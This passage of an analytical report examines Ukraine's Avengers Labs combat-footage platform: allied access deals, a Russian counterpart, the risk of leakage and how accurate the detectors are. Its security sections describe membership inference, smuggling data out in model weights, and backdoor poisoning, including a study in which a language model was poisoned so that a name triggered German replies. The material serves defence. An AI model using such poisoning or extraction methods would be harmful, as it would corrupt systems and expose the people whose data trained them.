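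Little is public about what Germany received. Its adoption of the DELTA software in November included no combat data, so any German access to data must rest on the April deal or a later one. The April announcement fit a broader programme of joint production. On 14 April Ukraine announced at least seven agreements between Ukrainian and German companies, according to Janes' *Ukraine signs deals with Germany, displays domestically produced weapons* (2026). Two of the joint ventures were to build interceptor drones, which depend heavily on models that recognise aerial targets.

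Reports of the British deal mix up two dates. On 24 August Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a partnership that would make access possible. On 25 September the British defence ministry announced its arrangement with the platform and invited companies to propose projects, especially for equipment that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails. The figure of 12 companies that Mukhina reports is the most the scheme will take, and does not show how many had begun training.

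### Whether partners receive the video

News of these agreements often makes it sound as if Ukraine is handing over its archive. The British government wrote of access to a database, which it called a "goldmine of battlefield data". DroneXL described a platform that takes in about 100,000 drone feeds a month, but that figure is the workload of DELTA's detection software.

The more detailed accounts agree that partners can train models on the data but cannot take the data away. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, published in March, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promised training without direct access to sensitive databases. Resolution 310 bans copying, which has the same effect. Livingstone reports the same arrangement for British companies, and the ministry repeated it for Denmark in November. Because these statements cover different partners over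 eight months, any report about Avengers Labs that mentions "sharing data" is best read as referring to training access.

This may not hold for every arrangement outside Avengers Labs. The 2025 British deal referred to frontline data going into production lines, and Fedorov's statement about Germany could cover copies of the data as well as training on it. Enabled Intelligence has a library of Ukrainian footage in the United States, so at least some video has left Ukraine by a different route. The ministry controls access to its own platform but not to all Ukrainian combat video.

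### What Ukraine receives

Ukraine charges its own companies nothing because it wants better drones from them. The ministry argues that a private company could hardly build a dataset of this size and quality on its own, which seems right. Even a firm with several combat units as customers would see only those units' sectors of the front and whatever its own cameras recorded.

What Ukraine gets from allies in return is less definite. In March the ministry spoke of faster progress on autonomous systems and new technology for the front. Britain promised that its universities, researchers and technology companies would help with urgent Ukrainian problems. This help could be valuable, but nobody outside the two governments can tell how many researchers will work on Ukrainian requests or who will own what they make.

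At about the same time, Britain also agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information about British components of the SCALP long-range missile, so that Ukraine could set up its own assembly lines. Defense Magazine's *Ukraine Exchanges Data for British Missiles and Technology* (2026) treats the missile decision and access to Avengers Labs as a trade, and DroneXL counts the decision as part of what Britain gave for that access. The British announcement mentions them together but does not make one a condition of the other. Negotiators may well have linked them in private. Still, Britain had helped to arm Ukraine for years without access to Avengers Labs, so it might have made the missile decision anyway.

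Denmark's agreement with Ukraine contains the clearest exchange. The two countries are to develop new models that both armed forces can use, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). The Danish defence ministry did not specify which military tasks the models would perform or when they would be ready. If the plan works, Ukraine will get a trained model in return for its data. The published terms do not require other partners to provide one, so a British company could in principle build a useful detector on the platform and sell it to Ukraine at full price.

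### From the front to British bases

Three British companies already had pilot projects when the leaders signed the August agreement. Sintela, in Bristol, makes fibre-optic sensing equipment. Mind Foundry, in Oxford, develops AI, and Skyral, in London, makes software for modelling and simulation. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that the three are involved in two projects.

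The first project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. In the usual form of this technique, a laser sends short pulses down the cable, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter a little of the light back. Footsteps or digging strain the glass and change the returning light. The delay shows where the disturbance is:

distance = speed of light in the fibre × delay ÷ 2.

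Light travels through glass at about 200 million metres a second, so a round-trip delay of 100 microseconds puts the disturbance 10 kilometres along the cable. A trained model then has to classify the source of the vibration as a person, a vehicle, an animal or the wind.

The first announced product of the agreement about battlefield data is a surveillance system in Britain. The British government said the system was about to go into use at a defence site "to protect bases from protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence", and that airports, prisons, railways and energy plants could use the technology later.

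The government has good reason to guard its bases. In June 2025 activists broke into RAF Brize Norton and sprayed paint into the engines of two aircraft, and an alarm that detected them at the fence could have helped. A buried cable is also less intrusive than a camera drone, because it films nobody and cannot identify a face.

Protesters, spies and dog walkers near a fence produce much the same vibrations in the cable, so the guards who receive an alert have to work out who is there and whether that person is doing anything wrong. Peaceful protest outside a base is generally lawful in Britain, while breaking in is a crime. The announcement blurs that difference by naming protesters together with hostile agents. The cable's range adds to the problem, because it could detect people gathering on a public road well before anyone touched the fence.

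It is also unclear which Ukrainian data the project used. The British government says the Avengers data comes from daylight cameras and infrared sensors, but pictures of tanks would do little to help a model recognise footsteps from a cable's vibrations. The developers may have used other Ukrainian recordings, or used video to confirm what passed over a test cable. Either way, the "Ukrainian data" in the pilot probably isn't the set of labelled frames Avengers Labs is known for, and the published access terms may not apply to it.

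Those terms would not clearly prevent domestic use. Resolution 310 is about developing military-purpose goods, which covers a sensor for a military base more clearly than one for a prison. But if a model is lawful at the base, the company could install the same weights at the prison without returning to the Ukrainian platform. The Ukrainian crews who recorded the data took risks to defend their country, and nobody has reported asking them about its use in British prisons. Some might not mind, particularly if Ukraine gets weapons in return.

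The second project, on low-power AI chips for drones, robots and other autonomous systems, is more directly relevant to the war. The defence source told Rozouvan that Britain was also considering using the Avengers data for decision support and target identification, which would go well beyond both pilots. Models trained on Ukrainian footage would then help Britain decide whom or what to attack.

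### Russia's data service

In October 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced its own service, which gives drone developers access to a repository of processed video from combat flights, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). The video comes from first-person-view drones, other multirotor drones and fixed-wing aircraft. More than 40 organisations had joined. The ministry said certified security systems protected the data and controlled access, using encryption and authentication.

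All of this comes from the Russian ministry through a state news outlet. The ministry did not disclose the amount of video, the conditions for joining or any example of a trained model. "Processed" could mean that people have labelled the frames, or only that someone has cut the recordings into clips and removed the on-screen text. It is also unclear whether developers train models inside the service or download the video. Comparing the 40 organisations with the 130 companies in the Dataroom by number would therefore mean little, because what each group could achieve also depends on the size of its members and how well the video is labelled.

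The announcement is still broadly plausible. Russia flies enough drones to fill such an archive, and its developers need the same kind of training data as Ukraine's. The main difference is the intended users. Ukraine designed Avengers Labs partly to attract foreign partners, while the Russian ministry mentioned only developers and strengthening its own armed forces. If Russia later opened the service to its allies, they would get footage of the same war from the Russian side, with Ukrainian vehicles and positions as the targets.

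### How much bargaining power the data give

Steckler and Winter-Levy make the strongest argument for Ukraine's approach. Most countries cannot match the computing power and investment of the United States and China, so they need something that the leading AI powers want and cannot easily make. Their example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every advanced chip factory needs. Ukraine has combat data, and even the United States lacks enough usable military data of its own. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but a senior navy technologist said that the fleet captured only "minuscule percentages" of it.

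Their argument depends on the form of the deal. A country that hands over its videos is paid once, but if it keeps them it can change the terms or withdraw access, and its partners have to return for new material. Ukraine applies the same thinking elsewhere. Zelenskyy has restricted drone exports that lack government approval and asked Gulf states for money and technology in return for help against drones. OSW's *Build with Ukraine* (2026) finds that Kyiv is tightening control over industrial cooperation to limit the loss of expertise and skilled workers to other European countries.

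The comparison with ASML makes Ukraine's position look stronger than it is, however. A chip factory cannot copy the machine it buys, but a developer who has trained on Avengers data can take away much of the benefit in a small model file. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that partners who walk away would lose the data they had already trained on as well as new data. They would lose the new data, but they would lose the benefit of the earlier data only if the licence made them delete their models and Ukraine could check that they did. No published term provides for either.

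How much power remains after the first training run depends on how quickly a model goes out of date. Suppose a model loses half of its military value every *h* months. After *t* months, the share left is

share of value left = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*).

A partner that stopped training would keep 25% of the value after a year if the half-life were six months, but 79% if it were three years, so in the second case it could leave without losing much. These half-lives are invented, but the real ones must differ between products. The outline of a howitzer changes slowly, so a partner could train a model to recognise it once and need little new data. Enemy drones and their pilots' tactics change within months, which gives Ukraine more leverage over companies that build interceptors.

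Rapid change is also a disadvantage for Ukraine. Partners come back because they need new data, and most of it comes from the fighting. If a ceasefire lasted a year, the same six-month half-life would leave the existing archive with a quarter of its value, just when Ukraine might need help to rebuild its forces. Ukraine would be wise to exchange access for lasting things, such as factories, shared ownership of models or the right to use whatever its partners develop. By that standard, the missile assembly lines are a better return than a promise of research support.

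Ukraine's ability to refuse access is limited too, because it depends on its partners for weapons and money. Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that a threat to cut partners off from the data would probably hurt Ukraine more than it hurt them. Terms that are too strict could also push allies towards simulated data or their own collections. Ukraine and its partners depend on each other, but Ukraine depends more. Denmark, for example, can defend itself for now without Avengers Labs, while Ukraine would struggle without foreign air defence.

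The spread of models trained on the footage is the harder problem, because the measures that protect Ukraine's bargaining power do little to contain it. A locked archive stops partners from copying videos, but a licensed company can still put its model into a thousand drones, sell them to another government or lose one to an enemy who recovers the chip. Each new partner adds companies and subcontractors, and each of them can train several models. Ukraine accepts this in its own defence, and it would be unreasonable to ask a country under attack to delay useful weapons until every later buyer is known. Its allies are under less pressure, so Britain and Denmark could, with little harm to the war effort, require their companies to register each model trained on the platform, report any sale and seek permission for a new use.

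## How data can leak to an adversary or be corrupted by one

Russia has more reason than anyone to want Ukraine's combat footage, because it would show how Ukrainian drone crews work and what their software fails to detect. Russia would also gain from corrupting the data, because a model trained on wrong data can miss targets or pick the wrong ones. Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (keeping data secret) and integrity (keeping it correct). Measures that protect one sometimes weaken the other. For example, withholding a clip's location from an archive's users helps keep it secret but makes the clip harder for them to verify.

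### What footage gives away

Trees, roads and craters in the background of combat footage can identify the place even after someone has deleted the coordinates. If the recording starts at take-off, it also shows where the crew was. On-screen text may name the unit, and any audio may include the operators' voices.

Other secrets become clear only when many clips are compared. Footage of a few hundred strikes by one brigade would show how high its pilots fly, from which side they approach and how long they take to attack after a reconnaissance drone finds a target. Russia could also see which of its vehicles are missing or rare in the archive, and the models probably miss those.

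These secrets lose value at different speeds. A drone crew may leave its position the same day, while a tactic stays useful until the other side adapts. Footage of a soldier's face can put relatives in occupied territory at risk for years.

### How it could get out

Theft is the most obvious way for data to reach an adversary. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that attackers had used a hijacked defence ministry email account to send DELTA users a false warning about security certificates. The message led to malware that stole files. This kind of attack can succeed if just one user is careless, even when the ministry protects its servers well.

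Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's cloud systems are based outside the country. This keeps them away from Russian missiles, but makes Ukraine depend on the security of foreign data centres and the links to them.

The defence ministry says an international company spent two months checking DELTA against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations, according to Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment*. The check covered Vezha and the Avengers detection software. In its announcement, the ministry did not name the company or mention Avengers Labs, where outside firms train. The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the expected protections are in place, but checking a list of requirements is a weaker test than having a skilled team try to break in.

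Annotators, administrators and developers already work with the data, so they can leak it without breaking in. One of them might sell it, or hand it over under threat. Each new company on the platform adds more insiders whom the ministry has never met.

Sharing data with partners also exposes it to weaknesses in their security. In December 2025 Brigadier Jamie Balfour, head of digital strategy at the British defence ministry's digital arm, called his own forces' data and network "exceptionally vulnerable", according to Rozouvan, in *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over ‘exceptionally vulnerable' networks*. Eight months later Britain signed the partnership that led to its access to Avengers Labs. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* includes a promise of "trusted safeguards" on data, intellectual property and exports, and allows the two countries to extend the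 results to other allies by mutual agreement, but it states that it creates no legally binding obligations. If British companies hold only trained models, a breach in Britain would expose those models but not the video, which would remain in Ukraine. A breach would be worse at a company with its own copy of the video, such as the seller of the commercial library that Zavadska (2026) described in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, because the footage itself could leak.

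Finally, data can leak at the front when a drone carrying a model crashes without burning and the adversary recovers it. Ukrainian researchers found unencrypted data on a computing module from Russian drone wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New York Times. The data included terrain images and code that showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

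Russia claims to have done something similar. Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026) reports a December 2026 statement by Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer of a Russian drone centre. He said that his engineers had opened the "brain" of a Ukrainian Hornet strike drone and made it fly simulated missions until they understood how it worked. He also claimed access to the drone's protocols and "data libraries". Kuzyakin offered no proof and has an interest in impressing his audience, but the claim is believable given what Ukrainians found in Russian wreckage. However, a "data library" on a drone need not contain any training footage, because the drone needs only the finished model to fly.

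### What a model remembers

Someone who has a model but not its training data can still learn something about that data. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, distinguishes working out whether a particular sample was in the training set, known as membership inference, from recovering the sample itself.

*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) uses a game to describe how an adversary might work out whether an image was in a model's training set. One player trains a model on a set of images, then flips a coin to decide whether to give an opponent an image from that set or a new one from the same source. The opponent may query the model and must say which kind of image it is. Random guessing is right half the time, so if the opponent reliably does better, the model is leaking information about its training data.

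Models tend to do better on images they were trained on, and this is the main clue that an image was in the training data. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.97 for a truck in its training data and 0.70 for a similar truck that wasn't, so the losses are about 0.03 and 0.36. A low loss alone is weak evidence, since some trucks are easy to recognise anyway. Stronger methods therefore involve training comparison models, some with the image and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

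Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, used membership inference to identify 8.4% of the training images of a classifier with ten classes while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. For a classifier with 100 classes, they identified 27.6% at the same error rate. Such methods used to require hundreds of comparison models. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, instead trained a few models to imitate the target, and outperformed earlier methods with less than 5% of the computation.

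The risk to a combat archive is smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose Russian analysts had 10,000 candidate frames, of which 100 were in the training set. At the rates for the ten-class model, they would correctly identify about eight of the 100 and wrongly flag about ten others. They would also need to have the frames already, and anyone who has a stolen Ukrainian frame has little need to know whether a model was trained on it.

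An adversary would find it more useful to know whether the training data included any sample from a given range than whether it included one particular sample. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) describes earlier work by Tao and colleagues that tests for this by scoring many samples from the range and combining the scores. An army could use the result to judge whether the enemy had footage of a new vehicle. But if it has captured the model, it can run its own pictures of the vehicle through the model and see whether the model detects it. That reveals the model's blind spots directly, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

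Several conditions make leakage worse, and drone developers are likely to meet some of them:

- Access to the weights usually gives stronger signals than access to the outputs alone, as *LeakBoost* (2026) explains. A readable module from a crashed drone gives exactly that.
- Models trained on small datasets are especially exposed, according to *PQFed* (2025), as are models that do much better on training images than on new ones. A developer who trains on a narrow selection of the Avengers frames may end up with both problems.
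- Models hardened against deliberately misleading images leak more, and the leakage grows with the hardening, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Military developers have an obvious reason to harden their models.

Recovering a whole training image is much harder from a detector, which outputs boxes and scores, than from a model that generates images. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that repeated prompting can make image generators reproduce training samples. Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, generated 500 pictures for each caption and recovered about 100 of the originals, a tiny share. They chose duplicated images because a model memorises those most easily, and drone video is full of near-duplicates.

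This could matter for Ukraine's partnerships, since the British declaration lists synthetic data among the subjects for joint research. A generator trained on combat frames may occasionally reproduce a real one if nobody first removes near-duplicates from the training data, so sharing synthetic frames instead of real ones may be less safe than it looks.

### What the Avengers safeguards stop

Companies can't download the Avengers frames. The ministry also anonymises the data, releases it after a delay and vets the companies that apply.

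The ban on downloads addresses the worst case, where a careless or dishonest company loses millions of frames at once. It doesn't protect the ministry's own servers, and if developers can view frames, it does little to stop someone from photographing a screen. A dishonest developer might also smuggle images out in the model file. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in 2017 that malicious training code could make a model store part of its training data while still performing well. A 50-megabyte file can hold at most about 100 half-megabyte frames, too few to copy the archive, but 100 well-chosen frames could do damage. The ministry can reduce this risk by inspecting the training code or allowing only its own.

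Delaying access to footage protects things that move. By the time a developer trains on a clip, the crew has probably left, though a bridge, bunker or trench line may still be there. The ministry hasn't published the length of the delay. A longer delay is safer but gives developers older data, which is a serious problem for companies whose interceptors must recognise a new drone within weeks.

How much anonymisation helps depends on what the ministry removes, which Livingstone does not specify. Deleting unit names, coordinates and sound would be straightforward, but hiding landscape that reveals the location is much harder. The ministry could crop each frame tightly around the target, but the detector would then train on little of the empty ground it has to learn to ignore.

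Vetting keeps out companies with visible ties to Russia, but a company that was honest when it applied can still be hacked later. The criteria that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists don't cover the security of a company's computers or the loyalty of its staff, although a licence could add such conditions. British firms also have to pass Ukrainian export-control procedures before they get access, according to Компьютерное Обозрение, so Ukraine does not rely entirely on London's selection.

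All four measures protect the frames. The model leaves the platform, because it is useless to a drone pilot anywhere else. By late September 2026 more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training on Avengers Labs, and three of the resulting products were in use at the front. Suppose that only one flight in 1,000 ends with a module that the enemy can read. The chance that Russia has recovered at least one is then

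1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

after 1,000 flights, and above 99.99% after 10,000. A sensible developer will assume that Russia eventually gets the model. Encrypting the module's storage makes the work harder, particularly if a protected chip holds the key. But the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, and it may crash before it can erase anything.

The ministry could also run its own membership tests. Before a model leaves the platform, staff could check how well they can tell its training frames from frames they held back, and send it back for retraining if it leaks too much. The methods that need less computation make this more practical. The same tests could help show whether a model on sale abroad was trained on Avengers data, although a positive result would not be conclusive.

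### Differential privacy and its limit

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Here the computation is a training procedure *M* with deliberate randomness in it. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in a single frame, and any set *S* of models that training might produce. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

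Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one frame can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε is 0.1. Anyone who examines the model then learns very little about whether that frame was in the training data, no matter how much computing power they have or what else they know. This guarantee is much stronger than showing that the model resists a particular attack. Developers usually achieve it by limiting each frame's influence on each training step and adding random noise to the step. Most practical versions also allow a small probability δ that the bound fails.

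Sensitive information, such as a crew's position or a brigade's habits, is rarely confined to one frame. It appears throughout a flight, so the privacy analysis should measure the effect of adding or removing the whole flight. If removing one frame can multiply the probability of a given output by up to e^0.1, removing 100 frames can multiply it by up to e^(100 × 0.1) = e^10.

| Frames that share the secret | ε for the group | Largest change in probability |
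|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 times |

A factor of 22,000 is almost no guarantee. Real leakage is often far below the bound, but the bound no longer rules out that the model leaks the flight. A developer can instead protect whole flights at ε = 0.1, but the noise then has to hide the combined influence of 100 frames, which reduces accuracy. Even this would not protect a unit that appears in fifty flights.

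Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that image classifiers trained with differential privacy lost the most accuracy on under-represented groups. In a combat dataset, these groups could include rare radar vehicles and, if annotators label them, ambulances.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect against an adversary who captures a model and tests it directly. It hides the contribution of individual records but preserves general patterns, such as a model's tendency to miss howitzers under nets. The ministry's published descriptions of Avengers Labs do not mention the technique. It might be worth using for clips that show identifiable people, where a few frames can be the information that needs protecting.

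### Decoys and disguises

An enemy can put false information into an archive without having access to it. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden decoys of American HIMARS rocket launchers. According to Ukrainian officials, Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed on their positions, and Russia fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. If the repository described in Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* contains clips of such decoys, Russian developers may be training models to mistake them for real launchers.

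Decoys do the most harm when they are mislabelled as real weapons in the test data as well as the training data. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes labelled "howitzer" and the test labels agree with 90 of them, giving a measured precision of 90%. If 15 of those 90 howitzers were inflatable, the true precision is 75%, but the test would not show this. The developer may prefer this detector to one that correctly ignored the decoys, because the test would count each ignored decoy as a missed howitzer.

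Disguises cause the opposite error. In 2024 Russian crews began covering tanks with large welded metal sheds to protect them from drones. An annotator labeling early footage could easily have put these tanks in another class, or mistaken them for farm buildings and drawn no box. A detector trained on the mislabeled frames is more likely to miss covered tanks.

Evidence from before or after the frame is the best defence against decoys. Engine heat suggests a real vehicle, though some manufacturers sell decoys that imitate it. Tracks in the mud help, and so does video of the strike's result, because an inflatable gun collapses while a real one burns or breaks. The ePoints rules require a second video, so they may have given the ministry an unusually good record for catching decoys after a hit. Once a decoy is identified, someone still has to relabel every earlier frame that shows it.

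If annotators can tell a discovered decoy from a real howitzer, a separate "decoy" class will help the detector learn the difference. If the decoy looks exactly like a real howitzer at that distance, labelling it as background would teach the detector to ignore real howitzers too. It is safer to leave such frames out of training and keep them for a test that shows users how easily a decoy fools the model.

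### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Poisoning that only lowers accuracy would show up in ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to detect American road signs and planted a backdoor in it by including images of stop signs that bore a small sticker and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector handled ordinary signs about as well as a clean one but misidentified more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. The result shows that a detector can learn a backdoor, but it is only weak evidence of how easily an enemy could plant one in Avengers, because the researchers controlled the training and an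 outsider would not.

Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data an attack requires, and most of the recent evidence comes from language models. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, however much clean data they added. Rando and Tramèr (2023), who poisoned the human ratings used to train chatbots, could not create a general backdoor with less than about 5% of the ratings. In the Avengers dataset, 250 frames would be 0.005% of the total, while 5% would be 250,000 frames. Neither figure applies directly to detectors, but the gap between them is a reason not to dismiss small amounts of poisoned data.

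*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made poison stronger, whereas both earlier results fit the common assumption that clean data either weakens poison or leaves it unchanged. In the main experiment, the researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction in reply to prompts with other names or none. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

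Longer training does not explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions and answers, the rate returned to zero.

They suggest that the model needs a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name always appear together, so training has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name and without the hidden influence of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses the idea:

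strength of the backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *m*)),

where *n* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* the number of clean ones, and *q* their similarity to the poison, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the predicted strength for 5,000 poisoned examples is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples. The formula gives the right general shape, but Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. It fails to explain, for instance, why another language model learned the behaviour from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

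In one experiment with images, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, then gave it 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They tested whether the patch would also make the network misread those other digits, which they had never poisoned.

| Added to the 500 poisoned digits | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 |
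|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

The poison was harmful on its own in this experiment, since the network classified patched images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without the clean data. The clean data spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had left alone. The network classified tiny, centred images and was far simpler than a detector that has to find a vehicle in a field. The experiment is a good reason to look for the same effect in detectors, but it doesn't establish that the effect occurs there.

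The usual way of accepting new data may be unsafe, because an archive that trains a trial model on each supplier's clips separately could approve a poisoned batch that does damage only after staff merge it with similar footage. Most footage in a large archive of drone video is similar. There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned the Avengers dataset. Most of its frames come through DELTA from known units, so an attacker would need a stolen account or a dishonest insider. Developers who collect video from social media are much more exposed to poisoning.

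### Catching corrupted data

Signed hashes reveal only changes made after signing, so earlier signing protects more. Ideally, the crew's own equipment signs the video before it reaches a server. A signature also shows whose key signed the clip, so reviewers who find one bad clip know to examine others signed with the same key.

Random checks work much better when reviewers make use of that information. If 250 of 5 million frames are poisoned, a reviewer would have to inspect about 60,000 random frames for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Now suppose that all 250 came from one supplier who contributed 2,000 frames. One in eight of that supplier's frames is bad, and checking 25 of them gives

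1 − (7/8)^25 = 96%.

Checking 25 frames from each of 500 suppliers means reviewing 12,500 frames, about a fifth of the work. The check depends on reviewers recognising a bad frame. They would notice a tank labelled as a truck, but they would miss poisoned data that looks ordinary, like the number lists in the language-model experiment.

Testers can instead check how the model behaves on held-back footage. If people who had no part in building the training set collect and label that footage, the test catches general damage and some shared labelling mistakes. It is unlikely to catch backdoors, because test images rarely contain the trigger. In the digit experiment, the network misread at most 0.3% of the unpatched digits, so it would have passed an ordinary test. Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they add unusual markings, overlays and lighting to the test images, and if they test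 the final model after all the data have been merged.

Developers can also compare sources by training one model on all the data and others that each leave out one supplier's data, then looking for images on which the models disagree. Clarke and colleagues' result makes these disagreements harder to interpret. If a backdoor depends on both poisoned data from one supplier and clean data from another, leaving out either supplier removes it, so the comparison may cast suspicion on the honest one. Training a model for every supplier also takes a lot of compute, although developers could group the suppliers first.

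Clarke and colleagues also propose removing features that identify a clip's source before the data is mixed, though they have not tested this. In drone footage, these features include the layout of the on-screen text, the shape of the frame and the marks left by compression. A model that can't distinguish the sources has fewer cues to use as a trigger, but a mark on the vehicle itself could still serve as one. The archive should record each clip's source separately, because reviewers need it.

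Outside developers can do few of these checks on Avengers, so they depend on the ministry to find bad clips. The ministry could let a few cleared reviewers from partner states inspect random samples inside the platform, which would keep all the footage under Ukraine's control. Such inspections would fit under "joint assurance", which the British declaration lists as an area of cooperation between the two governments.

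## What the trained models can and cannot recognise

The best-known performance figure for software trained on combat footage comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, which owns the data. In August 2026 the ministry announced that the detection system in DELTA, which it trained on the Avengers dataset, finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. The system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, which shows how widely the ministry uses it but not how accurate it is.

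The 70% is a recall figure, and it is hard to interpret because the ministry did not publish a description of the test. The ministry also did not publish a false-alarm rate, or separate results for tanks and infantry or for clear and foggy weather.

Nobody knows how many targets an hour of video contains, so the ministry presumably compared the software's detections with targets that people had found. Suppose a set of recordings shows 1,000 targets and analysts find 800 of them. If the software detects 560 of those 800, its measured recall is 70%. But if it also misses the 200 that the analysts overlooked, its true recall is 56%.

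It also matters whether the test counted frames or vehicles. Suppose a tank stays in view for ten frames and the software gets credit for finding it once. A detector that finds the tank in only 11.3% of frames could then still score

1 − (1 − 0.113)^10 = 70%.

This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames look alike and a detector tends to repeat its mistakes, so the per-frame figure would be higher than 11.3%. An analyst watching a live stream may need only one alert, while a drone steering towards the tank has to keep detecting it.

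### Hit rates and confidence scores

The other widely quoted figure is a CSIS estimate from early 2025, based on interviews with Ukrainian operators and manufacturers, that autonomous guidance raises the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two estimates are consistent, because a unit needs five to ten attempts on average at a success rate of 10–20% and fewer than two at 70–80%.

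How much a unit gains depends on how skilled its pilots are. CSIS found that highly skilled operators already succeeded 30–50% of the time, so the same guidance would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. For a novice who hits one target in ten, it would multiply the rate by seven or eight. These are estimates from people who use or sell the systems. Nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance.

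A hit in these figures means that the drone landed within what operators call a "reasonable radius" of the target, so it may have struck a tank but missed the weak part of the armour. More importantly, the pilot had already chosen the target, so the estimate measures steering rather than recognition. Some guidance software does not recognise anything. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes a homing system on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, that follows a moving object by its contrast with the background. If the pilot locked on to a bus, the system would follow it as readily as an armoured vehicle.

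A third kind of number comes from company demonstrations. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems claimed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that his company's model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. His screen showed a percentage above each vehicle, which reached 90% for some nearby vehicles and was lower for those farther away. These percentages are the model's confidence scores. They match its accuracy only if, for example, about 80 of every 100 detections scored at 80% are correct, and a developer has to check that against labelled footage. Neural networks often give scores that are higher than their actual accuracy.

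An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that good pilots could see, although developers had trained the models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. He expected detection to improve. His account doesn't contradict the ministry's figure, since a system with 70% recall misses three targets in ten, and DELTA's software can run on larger computers than a small drone can carry.

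Distance explains some of the misses. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a tank 7 metres long spans about 39 pixels at 300 metres, 12 at 1 kilometre and 6 at 2 kilometres. A zoom lens puts more pixels on the target but narrows the view. "Jack", the National Guard developer, said that reliability drops quickly once a target spans only a few pixels, which is why he considers good optics as important as good software.

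### Why recall is not enough

A detector with 70% recall can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how common targets are. Suppose it examines 100,000 objects, finds 70% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The 2% is an assumption, because the ministry has not published the real rate.

| Targets among 100,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
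| 1,000 | 700 | 1,980 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,900 | 65% |
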